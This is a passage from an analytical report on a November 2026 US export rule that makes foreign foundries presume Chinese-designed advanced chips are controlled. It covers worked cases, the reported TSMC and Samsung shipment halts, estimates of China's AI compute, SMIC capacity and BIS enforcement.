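#### A German designer not on the approved list

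A company in Dresden with no Chinese owner designs a 16 nm chip for cars. It is not on the approved list, but it meets the conditions for an authorized designer and has agreed to give TSMC the information for the reports to BIS.

TSMC starts with the same presumption as it does for the Shanghai company, but it can accept the German company's data sheet, which puts the chip well below the thresholds. TSMC can then send the chips to Dresden without a licence. It can also send them straight to a car factory in Shanghai, because an ordinary 16 nm chip does not need a licence for China once someone has overcome the presumption. If the German company loses its authorized status after 31 December 2026 because it has not applied for approval, the November rule still lets TSMC count the transistors, as the company is German-owned and in Germany.

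The presumption still has an effect here, even though BIS has abolished the worldwide licence requirement and a true 3A090.a chip can now go to Germany without a licence. Suppose the company has let its authorized status lapse and has a second product, a large processor for telephone networks with 40 billion transistors and very little capacity for AI. TSMC cannot accept the company's data sheet, and the transistor count is too high, so the presumption stands.

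TSMC now needs no licence to ship this processor to Dresden. The January 2025 text would have required one, though BIS later stopped enforcing that requirement. But the presumption still applies wherever the foundry or OSAT is responsible for shipping the chip. If the German company wants TSMC to deliver the processors to a customer in China, or to send the wafers to a packaging plant in Malaysia, TSMC must treat them as data-centre AI chips and obtain a licence. It cannot use the manufacturing exception for the Malaysian plant either, because the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

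The company can avoid most of this by having the chips packaged in Taiwan and sent to Dresden. It can then classify them by their actual performance, because the presumption binds only foundries and OSATs. If their performance is as low as the company claims, it may ship them to China without a licence under 3A090. So for a German designer, the presumption mainly restricts direct deliveries from Asian factories, which are often the cheapest and quickest. The presumption also gives the company a reason to apply for approval before the new year.

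If a Chinese group bought the German company, TSMC could no longer accept the company's data sheet or a transistor count, and would need a licence to send it even the car chip in Dresden.

#### A Chinese designer at 28 nm

The Shanghai company gives up on 16 nm and redesigns its phone processor for TSMC's 28 nm process, which has planar transistors. The presumption does not apply to this process, so TSMC does not need to count transistors or ask for a statement from an approved designer. As long as the company is not on a restricted list, TSMC can ship the chip to Shanghai without a licence under the 3A090 controls.

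The chip is still subject to the performance thresholds, but they would be hard to reach at 28 nm. TSMC's 16 nm process has about twice the density of its 28 nm one. At 28 nm, the largest die a printing machine can normally expose, 858 square millimetres, would therefore hold roughly 10.7 billion transistors, about half as many as the V100. With the V100's performance per transistor, its TPP would be about 1,000. A designer would need five such dies in one package to reach 4,800, and more in practice because 28 nm transistors are slower. TSMC has guarded against this in its own guidance by excluding Chinese designers' 28 nm and 40 nm orders that need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging.

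Moving to 28 nm makes the company's paperwork easier but its product worse. The die grows from 80 square millimetres to about 160. TSMC says 16 nm can use 70 per cent less power than 28 nm, so the new chip could need more than three times as much power to run at the same speed. That may be acceptable in a television, which plugs into the wall, but it would drain a phone's battery, and for a phone the company might do better to buy a processor from MediaTek.

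## Which orders stopped, and who is affected besides AI companies?

TSMC and Samsung stopped some shipments to Chinese customers in the week the rule took effect. The stoppage affects phone and car processors as well as AI chips. Neither company has said which products it is holding back, and most details come from unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times, Reuters and Nikkei Asia.

| What happened | Reported by | Basis |
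|---|---|---|
| TSMC and Samsung told Chinese customers that they would hold back certain processors until licences came through | Financial Times, 19 November | Several unnamed people |
| TSMC ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nm and below, and limited Chinese designers to older processes | Reuters, 20 November | Two unnamed people who had reviewed TSMC's guidance |
| TSMC put shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers on hold while it reviewed compliance | Nikkei Asia | Apparently unnamed people |
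| TSMC knows of the new rule and will comply with it "as applicable" | TSMC, in an email to Reuters | The company itself |

TSMC added in its email that it does not comment on market rumours, The Straits Times reported, so it has confirmed neither the halt nor the guidance. But some kind of halt is almost certain, because the law now bars TSMC from shipping Chinese-designed 16 nm chips to China without a licence. The scale of the halt and the names of the customers are uncertain.

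Samsung's position is less clear than TSMC's. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) reports that the Financial Times named two of Samsung's Chinese customers, Kunlun (the AI chip unit of the search company Baidu) and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok). The same article says that Samsung has not stopped every chip it makes for them and that nobody has confirmed how much it is holding back. Seoul Economic Daily, however, reported that Samsung has halted shipments to both, according to *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026).

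The accounts also differ on who is applying for the licences. According to 김 (2026), in *엔비디아도 부족한데 삼성·TSMC까지?*, the Financial Times reported that the foundries are holding shipments while applications to the Commerce Department go through. Faisal says the foundries are applying, but Reuters wrote that the customers must obtain the licences. The company that ships the goods, here the foundry, usually applies, but it would need the designer's help to describe the chip.

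Chips that were already on their way on 19 November must arrive by 21 December, according to the Japanese phone news site すまほん!!'s *中国メーカー独自SoC「玄戒O3」に危機？* (2026). A plain count of 30 days would end on Saturday, 19 December.

### Designers outside China

Nikkei reports that the holds also affect non-Chinese chip designers. Some of them may be in Malaysia, Singapore or another country on BIS's list, where a chip can no longer be cleared by its transistor count. (Faisal's version of the list has Vietnam instead of Brazil, which is in the rule.) Designers in those countries can still apply for approved status.

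Other designers may not have lost any route. TSMC could be holding their chips only until it establishes who owns them, and those holds should be short. Nikkei mentions only "several" unnamed developers, so its report does not show how many fall into each group.

### TSMC's guidance

Under the guidance described to Reuters, Chinese designers can generally still order chips at 28 nm and 40 nm, as long as the chips do not use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or need advanced packaging. TSMC's staff must also look more closely at where a customer operates, its parent companies and major shareholders, who packages its chips and what route the chips take. The checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia.

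BIS requires most of this checking anyway. The checking matters most in Taiwan, Europe and Japan, where the rule's location test does not catch front companies.

TSMC's limits on older processes go further than the rule. The presumption does not cover planar 28 nm chips, even those with HBM or advanced packaging, so TSMC could judge each design by its performance, but it turns away the whole category. The reported guidance does not mention TSMC's 20 nm process, which is also planar and outside the presumption. Reports may have simply left it out, since 28 nm and 40 nm are much more widely used.

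TSMC is probably cautious because of packaging. A 28 nm die is a poor AI processor on its own, but it can sit in a package with faster dies from another foundry and connect them to each other and to memory. TSMC would then have helped build an AI chip whose main computing dies it had not made and could not easily check. Refusing HBM and advanced packaging avoids most of these cases and has little effect on ordinary customers, because a typical television or household chip uses neither.

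TSMC also has more to lose from a shipment that violates export rules than from a lost order. The Sophgo investigation still appears to be open, and a fine can reach twice the value of a transaction. If TSMC keeps half the price of an order as gross profit, a maximum fine on that order would cancel the profit on four orders of the same size.

Foreign companies involved in evasion could face more than a fine. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider Entity List designations and temporary export bans for them. A foundry that could not buy American machines or spare parts would struggle to keep its advanced factories running. Holding an order is also safer for TSMC than shipping it, because TSMC can lift an unnecessary hold next month but cannot recover chips that have reached the wrong customer.

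### Why phone, television and car chips are caught

The presumption applies regardless of a chip's purpose. Phone processors use the newest processes to save battery power, and many television and car chips use 16 nm or 12 nm processes, which are cheaper. The presumption covers all these chips because they have non-planar transistors.

The January 2025 rule had no exemption based on a chip's use. A Chinese phone chip needed no licence because of its transistor count, whether or not its designer said it was for phones. Several accounts of the Financial Times story are therefore loose in saying that companies could previously avoid the licence by showing that a chip was not for AI.

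Morales says chip designers now have to prove that their products comply with US export rules. That description fits an authorized designer in Germany better than a Chinese one, who can now use such evidence only in a licence application.

Some car chips control a dashboard screen and do almost no AI work, while others run the neural networks that steer the car. Faisal lists autonomous-driving chips among those affected. A self-driving processor that performs 250 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,000, the same as Nvidia's V100. It would normally be exempt from 3A090.a because it is not meant for data centres, but the foundry cannot use that exemption while the presumption applies.

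### Xiaomi's own processor

Faisal, citing people briefed on the matter, names Xiaomi, one of China's largest phone makers, among the TSMC customers affected. Xiaomi did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It buys processors from other companies and also designs its own, under the name XRING. A すまほん!! headline asks whether the rule has put the latest, the XRING O3, in danger.

Xiaomi's published figures for the first chip in the series, the XRING O1 of 2025, show how far such a processor is from the chips that BIS wants to control. TSMC made it on a 3 nm process, with 19 billion transistors on 109 square millimetres. Its AI unit performs 44 trillion operations per second. If those are 8-bit operations, the unit's TPP is

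44 × 8 = 352

The lower 3A090.a threshold is 1,600. The graphics circuits would add to the total, but probably not enough to close a gap that large.

The O1 had 19 billion transistors, which was also well below the limit of 30 billion. TSMC could therefore have cleared it with a transistor count under the January 2025 rule, which probably explains how a Chinese company could put a 3 nm processor in its phones that year. The O3 may be larger, but since 19 November TSMC has needed a licence regardless of the chip's size, because Xiaomi is a Chinese company.

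Xiaomi can still buy processors from MediaTek or Qualcomm, since both are approved designers. A MediaTek processor may come from the same TSMC production line as an XRING chip and do more AI work. Xiaomi can therefore keep making phones, including expensive ones, but the rule puts its investment in chip design at risk. The rule also weakens Xiaomi's position in price negotiations with MediaTek and Qualcomm, because its own processor is no longer a dependable alternative.

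Reports that TSMC makes processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo are therefore easy to misread. Oppo closed its main chip-design unit in 2023, and most Oppo and Vivo phones use processors designed by MediaTek or Qualcomm. TSMC makes many of those processors and can still supply them.

The effect on television makers also depends on whose chips they buy. Chinese factories can keep using television chips from MediaTek and Realtek, another approved Taiwanese designer. Factories that buy from Chinese designers could run short, and switching to a Taiwanese supplier usually requires a new circuit board and new software. Over time, the rule is likely to move business from Chinese designers to their Taiwanese and American competitors.

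### Is the rule too broad?

Critics can fairly say that BIS has stopped chips that pose no AI risk. Nobody would train a large AI model on television processors or, judging by the O1's figures, on phone processors. BIS accepted a similar argument when it exempted recommender systems from the rule's new control on data centres because they "do not pose the same national security threat", but it included no similar exemption for consumer chips.

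The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also said very little about why consumer chips should need a licence. Its press release was entirely about remote access. BIS has said it needs to oversee companies that use advanced factories abroad, which is a reason to look at their orders but not an argument that phone chips are dangerous. The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's revisions were not widely expected and will have major effects on a broad range of industries.

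Companies can still export the chips if they get a licence. An industry source told the Financial Times that the US government would probably allow exports of consumer phone chips, according to 박. The same source warned that waiting for the licences could disrupt production considerably. Phone makers plan launches months ahead and can't build phones without the processors, so an approval that arrives a few months late may be of little use for that year's model.

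Another reply is that BIS cannot rely on what customers say their chips are for. For example, a die that TSMC made for Sophgo ended up in a Huawei AI processor. But that case supports the January 2025 rule better than the November 2026 one, because TSMC made Sophgo's chips before it had any duty to count transistors. The routes that BIS has now closed relied on a foundry's or packager's own count, so a customer could not qualify by lying about a chip's use.

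The transistor count had a different weakness, because a designer could divide an AI chip into pieces small enough to pass. Nobody can distinguish a phone processor with 19 billion transistors from a piece of an AI chip with the same number by transistor count alone. An engineer with the design file could quickly tell them apart, because graphics, camera and general-purpose circuits take up much of a phone processor's area. BIS could have asked the foundry for that kind of evidence instead of requiring a licence.

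A chip made on an old process can still be powerful enough to cause concern. In 2019, Samsung announced that it would make Baidu's first Kunlun processor at 14 nm. The chip uses HBM and performs up to 260 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits, that is a TPP of 2,080, slightly above the V100's.

The objection is very strong for a television chip with 2 or 3 billion transistors and fairly strong for a phone processor like the O1. It is much weaker for a self-driving processor, which is built to run neural networks and which a buyer might put on a server card. BIS has applied the same requirement to all three kinds of chip.

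### Licences and lost revenue

By early December there seemed to be no public reports of licences for any of the halted orders, resumed shipments or further BIS guidance on consumer chips. It is too soon to read much into this, because US rules give officials up to 90 days to resolve an application, and that period can pause while they wait for more information. An application filed on the day the rule took effect could still be pending in mid-February without being late.

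Neither foundry has given a figure for the halted orders. TSMC's accounts give a rough upper limit on its direct loss. Customers headquartered in China provided about 11 per cent of its revenue in 2024, or roughly $10 billion out of $90 billion. That figure includes chips made at 28 nm and older processes, which TSMC can still sell them, and chips for which BIS may grant licences. The actual loss should therefore be much smaller, unless Chinese orders have grown a lot since 2024 or the holds on non-Chinese designers last. TSMC can probably also sell some of the freed capacity to other customers, at least on the newest processes, where demand for AI chips is strong.

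Samsung may find the loss harder to absorb. Its foundry business is much smaller than TSMC's and has fewer large customers, so Baidu and ByteDance matter more to it. 이 reported on 17 November, before the suspensions became public, that the rule could hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies. Outside China, the packagers have also lost the fast track for designers in South-East Asia without approved status, who now have less reason to choose a Korean packager over any other.

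## How much does the rule limit China's supply of AI chips?

The rule probably cuts off only a few per cent of the AI computing power that Chinese companies can use. This estimate is based on partial figures, because nobody has published how many AI chips TSMC and Samsung were making for them. Some Chinese designers could lose far more, because they now have to compete for production at SMIC. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry.

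Researchers count computing power in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia AI chip that first shipped in 2022. The H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, which is one H100-equivalent. An A100 is a little under a third of an H100-equivalent. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, which can matter more than raw speed when a chip runs a trained AI model.

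### Which Chinese designers used foreign foundries?

The two AI chip designers named in reports of the halt, Baidu's Kunlun unit (Kunlunxin) and ByteDance, are both Samsung customers. Reuters also reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November, according to one source with direct knowledge. Reuters did not name the designers and could not verify the arrangements. The Commerce Department had told TSMC in November 2024 to stop making 7 nm AI chips for China, so the source may mean smaller chips that TSMC later cleared by counting their transistors.

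Kunlun was already moving production from Samsung to SMIC, according to 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a July article on a Chinese technology site. The article says Kunlun's chips were missing from a Chinese catalogue of "secure and reliable" AI chips in May 2026 because Samsung had made most of them. It also says that Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had brought its orders back from TSMC. The article is a weak source because most of its figures have no stated origin and it miscalculates Huawei's share of SMIC's wafers, giving 15,000 of 70,000 a month as 43 per cent instead of 21.

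| Designer | Foreign foundry | Process | AI chips sold to date, from any foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunlun (Baidu) | Samsung | 14 nm for the first model, unknown for the halted orders | About 200,000 |
| ByteDance | Samsung | Unknown | Unknown |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | TSMC, reportedly until some time before July 2026 | Unknown | About 470,000 |
| Unnamed designers | TSMC | 7 nm | Unknown |

The sales figures come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The estimate does not break the figures down by foundry.

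Investors seem to think that more companies are exposed, but the falls in AI chip designers' shares are poor evidence of who was using TSMC. On 19 November, Enflame's shares fell 20 per cent, MetaX's 15 per cent and Moore Threads' 8 per cent, according to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (Economic Observer, 2026). On 25 November, Biren's fell 25 per cent and Iluvatar's 19 per cent. Enflame and Iluvatar said that production was normal. BIS put Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List in 2023, so foreign foundries could hardly have been filling their orders openly. Their shareholders may have been worrying about new competition for SMIC's production lines.

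### What were the closed routes worth?

ChinaTalk's count gives an upper limit for the past. It covers chips already in China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | 701,000 | (see the text) |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | 204,000 | (see the text) |
| Chips imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
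| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for all Chinese designers, including Huawei, is 560,000 to 1.1 million. ChinaTalk's figures for these companies come mainly from company reports and estimates of chip sales. To estimate smuggling in 2025 and rented chips, it set a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity and ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The results are sensitive to single events. For example, news of one alleged smuggling plot, worth $2.6 billion, raised the median smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

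Foreign foundries would have supplied about 7 per cent of the total if they had made all the chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei. Kunlun and T-Head alone account for about 96,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.4 per cent, and SMIC may have made some of those chips. Several of the sales figures stop in mid-2025, so the count is somewhat out of date. 钛媒体 reports that Biren, Moore Threads, Iluvatar and MetaX sold 258,000 chips in 2025. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, that would be about 49,000 H100-equivalents, so including recent sales would not change the foreign foundries' share much.

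The rule affects future chips, and their number is unknown, but the old limit of 30 billion transistors also capped how much each one could contribute. To escape control, a densely built data-centre chip has to keep its total processing performance (TPP) below 1,600, a tenth of an H100's. A designer willing to misstate a chip's performance could exceed that. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a chip that used its 30 billion equally well could reach three-eighths of an H100's performance.

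| Chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips needed to match Huawei's estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled, with a TPP just under 1,600 | 0.10 | 8.7 million |
| Misdeclared, with the A100's performance per transistor | 0.17 | 5 million |
| Misdeclared, with the H100's performance per transistor | 0.375 | 2.3 million |

T-Head, the largest Chinese supplier after Huawei, has sold about 470,000 chips in total. So even with cheating, the closed routes are unlikely to have supplied nearly as many chips as Huawei produced.

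Their value may be higher because they could include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China is short of. Until 19 November, a foundry could use a transistor count to clear a package that contained HBM, and BIS's separate control on HBM does not cover memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese designer could therefore legally import foreign HBM as part of its own chip. Access to this memory may have been worth more than the processors.

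Suppose foreign foundries shipped 250,000 processors a year to China, each with a TPP of 1,600 and 32 gigabytes of HBM. The processors would add about 25,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 per cent of Huawei's estimated output in 2026. Their HBM would total 8 million gigabytes, about a third of the Chinese-made HBM that Huawei is expected to use that year. There are no public figures on how many of the chips actually shipped contained HBM.

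Some of this supply may also return. The Economic Observer writes that a designer can ask BIS to classify a chip in advance, and that a foundry can make the chip as usual if BIS finds that it isn't controlled. If that is right, the rule would mostly delay honest designers' chips rather than block them permanently.

### What can Huawei and SMIC make instead?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's own output. Huawei's total would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent using the ends of the estimated ranges that most favour Huawei.

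Epoch AI based the estimate on memory, which it considers the main limit on Huawei's production:

- 750,000 chips of the 950PR model use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories make in large quantities.
- 430,000 older 910C chips use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls, or that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- 240,000 chips of the 950DT model use Chinese-made HBM.
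- 80,000 more of the 950DT use HBM smuggled in 2026.

The smuggling figures are guesswork, as Epoch AI admits. It inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors.

Much of the 2026 output cannot be repeated. The 910Cs account for well over a third of it in H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects the stockpiles used to make them to run out during the year. Many of their logic dies also came from TSMC, through Sophgo. It is unclear how many SMIC made, and a speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* says the same of the earlier 910B. Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it relies on Chinese-made HBM alone.

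This also explains an apparent conflict with *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The paper argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That is inconsistent with a 4 per cent share, but roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of an almost 200-fold gap when only chips with Chinese-made HBM are counted.

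#### Does SMIC have room for more orders?

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. It called the estimate conservative and thought Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 wafers a month.

Huawei may need far fewer wafers than SMIC can make. Each Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and a standard wafer has room for about 143 such dies. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70 per cent of SMIC's much smaller phone dies work. The same number of defects per square millimetre would spoil about two-thirds of the Ascend dies, leaving 50 good ones per wafer, enough for 25 chips. On those assumptions, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s expected in 2026 would take about 3,600 wafers a month, or 6 per cent of SMIC's estimated capacity.

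Yet Chinese designers are reportedly queueing for SMIC's 7nm capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. 钛媒体 puts SMIC's limit at 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for 4.2 million. But making 2.6 million chips a year from 70,000 wafers a month would mean only about three chips per wafer, which is hard to believe even with very poor yields.

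Phone processors account for some of the difference, because SMIC makes those for Huawei too. SMIC's yields may also be worse than Epoch AI assumes, or much of the estimated capacity may not be working yet. If SMIC has spare capacity, a designer that has lost its place at Samsung is delayed by perhaps a year while it adapts its chip to SMIC's process. But if SMIC is full, each order moved there displaces another Chinese order, and China as a whole loses the chips that Samsung would have made.

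The quality of the replacement is easier to judge. SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits up to 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 found improved density but a significant gap in energy efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). A designer moving to N+3 from one of TSMC's latest processes would therefore need about twice the chip area for the same circuit, and more power to run it.

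#### Imported and rented chips

Changes in other US policies could easily affect China's supply of AI chips more than the foundry rule does. An H200, which BIS may now license for China case by case, has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. If BIS licensed 100,000 of them, they would provide slightly more computing power than all the Kunlun and T-Head chips sold so far. CFR estimates that 3 million H200s would exceed what China can produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

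Smuggling is also larger than the closed routes appear to have been, though estimates differ. Using a database of allegations, Epoch AI counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of ChinaTalk's median. Rented chips are the largest source in ChinaTalk's table, so the November rule's limits on data centres abroad could restrict Chinese companies more than its foundry provisions.

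### Could designers fall back on 28 nm?

TSMC will still make 28 nm chips for Chinese designers if the chips don't use HBM or advanced packaging. A comparison with the A100, which is made at 7 nm, shows how much a designer would lose by using 28 nm.

By TSMC's density figures, a circuit needs about six times as much silicon at 28 nm as at 7 nm. Nvidia's chips suggest a ratio closer to five. An A100 built at 28 nm would therefore need five or six dies of the largest size a lithography machine can normally print.

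Those dies would also be slower or hotter. Multiplying TSMC's figures for the steps from 28 to 16 nm and from 16 to 7 nm gives:

speed at the same power: 1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.2 times as high at 7 nm

power at the same speed: 0.30 × 0.35 ≈ 0.105, or about 9.5 times as high at 28 nm

The designer can run a few dies fast, which takes a lot of power, or run more than twice as many dies slowly. The table assumes that the A100 draws 400 watts, the rating of the version for large servers, and that all of that power goes to logic.

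| Way of matching one A100 | Dies | Power (watts) | Energy per 16-bit operation (trillionths of a joule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The A100 itself, at 7 nm | 1 | 400 | 1.3 |
| 28 nm, at the A100's clock speed | 5 to 6 | 3,800 | 12 |
| 28 nm, at 45 per cent of that speed | 11 to 13 | 890 | 2.9 |

These numbers are rough, because foundries choose flattering test circuits for such comparisons and some of the A100's power goes to its memory, which does not depend on the logic process. The A100 is also six years old. At the A100's performance per transistor, a designer would need about 16 fast or 36 slow dies to match an H100, and 8 fast or 18 slow ones to match an Ascend 950.

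#### Why connections matter more as dies multiply

Inside an A100, the arithmetic units exchange intermediate results over wires a few millimetres long and share one pool of fast memory. Twelve separate dies have to exchange results and share memory over connections between packages. The number of pairs that may need to exchange data grows from one with two dies to 15 with six and 66 with twelve. Designers rarely connect every pair directly, so some data has to pass through other dies on the way. This makes the dies wait longer for each other, and their real speed falls further below the theoretical total.

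Advanced packaging reduces this problem. Without it, the designer has to connect the dies across an ordinary circuit board, so designs that need more dies lose more from TSMC's ban on advanced packaging.

The ban on HBM is a little easier to work around. Huawei's 950PR reaches 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about the same as the A100, probably without HBM. Ordinary memory could give each of six dies a sixth of that bandwidth. But a large AI model would then be spread across six separate memories, and the dies would have to fetch data from one another over the same slow connections.

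A Chinese company could also have TSMC's 28 nm dies packaged in China. *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026) describes a growing number of Chinese packagers targeting AI chips. TSMC's checks on who packages a chip are probably meant to stop this. But a Chinese company would have little reason to try, because a 7 nm wafer holds about six times as much logic as a 28 nm one. Even if only a fifth of the dies on SMIC's 7 nm wafer work, it provides more computing power than a 28 nm wafer. For AI chips, 28 nm is useful mainly for supporting parts.

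### Does the rule hold China back or speed it up?

The Straits Times article says that TSMC's halt "could close one of the last remaining routes" to powerful Chinese AI processors. This is a fair description for independent designers, because a smaller company that loses Samsung or TSMC may have no other foundry to use. Huawei could not openly use TSMC anyway and has a strong position at SMIC. The claim is much weaker for China's total supply, because the figures above suggest a loss of a few per cent, and chips that obeyed the old limits could not match Nvidia's best. The claim would be stronger if the routes were bringing in a lot of HBM.

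The opposite view is that the rule removes little capacity and drives customers to Chinese suppliers. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, cites observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does. Investors also seem to expect some Chinese companies to benefit. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reports that by 1 December shares had risen sharply in Chinese makers of chip equipment and memory, packaging companies and Huawei's suppliers.

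The first half of this argument fits the numbers, but the second half is harder to support. SMIC earned its record revenue of $3.19 billion in the quarter that ended on 30 September, before the rule existed. Its co-chief executive attributed the unexpected growth to power, memory and controller chips for AI systems, which are different from the 7 nm processors at issue here. Kunlun had also begun moving to SMIC by the summer, so Chinese buyers' preferences had already started the shift that the rule is supposed to cause.

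SMIC already had enough demand to justify expanding. James reports that it was using 93.7 per cent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and telling customers to expect higher prices. But SMIC has trouble getting the machines it needs, and Huawei has trouble getting memory. An extra order from Kunlun solves neither problem, although it may let SMIC charge more and invest the profit.

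The argument is stronger for export controls as a whole, over several years. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese-made chips that already run popular AI models and are beginning to train them. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese AI companies that cannot get enough Nvidia chips find faults in Huawei's programming tools and help fix them. But this loop depends mostly on the shortage of Nvidia chips. The closed foundry routes supplied other Chinese designs, so closing them may send a few more developers to Huawei without changing much else.

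### What would settle the argument?

Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) say supply could suffer in the short term, depending on enforcement and Chinese capacity. The first hard evidence should come in spring 2027, because advanced wafers take about three months to make and Enflame, MetaX and Moore Threads, which are listed in Shanghai, must publish annual and first-quarter results by the end of April. If their shipments fall while Huawei's hold steady, the rule has hurt the smaller designers. If their shipments keep rising, either they did not depend on foreign foundries or SMIC had enough capacity to make their chips.

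Forecasts made before the rule provide a baseline for judging its longer-term effect. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027 and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of that year. If both companies far exceed these forecasts, that would support the idea that the rule sped up Chinese manufacturing, though subsidies or easier access to machines could also be the cause. Results near the forecasts would suggest that the rule made little difference.

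Capacity figures can still mislead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* warns that analysts of export controls tend to measure what is easy to count, and proposes computing power as the main measure. To estimate computing power, researchers need to know how many working chips the factories produce and whose dies are inside them. Teardowns are the best way to find out, but they may become rarer. According to American Affairs, China put TechInsights, which found TSMC's die in the Ascend 910B, on its Unreliable Entities List because of that work.

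## Can the rule be enforced, and how have other governments responded?

BIS can probably enforce the foundry provisions well against TSMC and Samsung, but poorly against a Chinese designer that hides its ownership behind companies in third countries. Few companies outside China can make chips at 16/14 nm or below, and they depend on American machines, so BIS knows whom to watch. The foundries' customers are far more numerous, and some may be newly registered companies.

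### How could BIS detect a breach?

BIS gets its most regular information from the foundries, which report each quarter what each authorized designer bought and how much. BIS might notice two designers with the same contact person, or a tiny company whose orders grow tenfold in a year. But the reports cover only authorized designers. A foundry can still clear chips for a German company that is not authorized by confirming that each chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, apparently without naming the company in any report. A front company therefore has a reason to keep its chips below that limit and use this route.

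Foundries mostly keep the records of their ownership checks in their own files. US export rules require companies to keep records for five years, so BIS can ask to see them after something has gone wrong. The records would show whether the foundry had asked sensible questions, though the customer may have lied.

A teardown gives stronger evidence, because a laboratory can recognise a foundry's process from the dimensions of the transistors and wiring. But it usually comes late. When TechInsights opened the Ascend 910B, TSMC had probably already made more than 2 million of the dies. BIS also can't identify the customer until someone matches the die to a foundry's order. And the laboratory needs a sample, which it may never get if a company designs AI chips only for its own data centres.

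BIS agents can't search a warehouse in Singapore or a packaging plant in Taiwan on their own authority, so they need local help. They got it when investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating possible diversion in 2024 and that BIS agents made an on-site check with Singaporean law-enforcement officials in June 2025. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. House Democrats have since asked whether anyone halted the inquiry.

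Taiwan has also brought cases. In August 2026, its prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from the server maker Super Micro, over exports of AI servers to China (ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, 2026). This case concerns finished AI hardware. Inspectors can check whether a server is where its buyer said it would be, but a custom chip from a foundry may look like any other until someone tests it.

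### Penalties, staff and budget

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can fine a company about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It generally doesn't have to prove intent. A wilful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. BIS can also deny a company access to American goods.

The maximum fine would be roughly four times TSMC's profit on an order, so a foundry that cared only about civil fines would gain by breaking the rule if BIS caught fewer than one in four illegal orders. Losing access to American machines would cost a foundry much more than the fine. But BIS would find it hard to cut TSMC off, because Nvidia, AMD and Apple depend on its factories. Either penalty would deter a front company less, because it owns no factory and its owners can replace it.

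BIS is small for the job. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for fiscal 2026, both less than TSMC's average daily revenue in 2024. In recent years it has had roughly 600 staff to handle all the products it controls, and only about a dozen export control officers abroad. The foundry change adds to its work because ordinary Chinese phone and television chips now need licence applications.

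### A Chinese owner behind foreign companies

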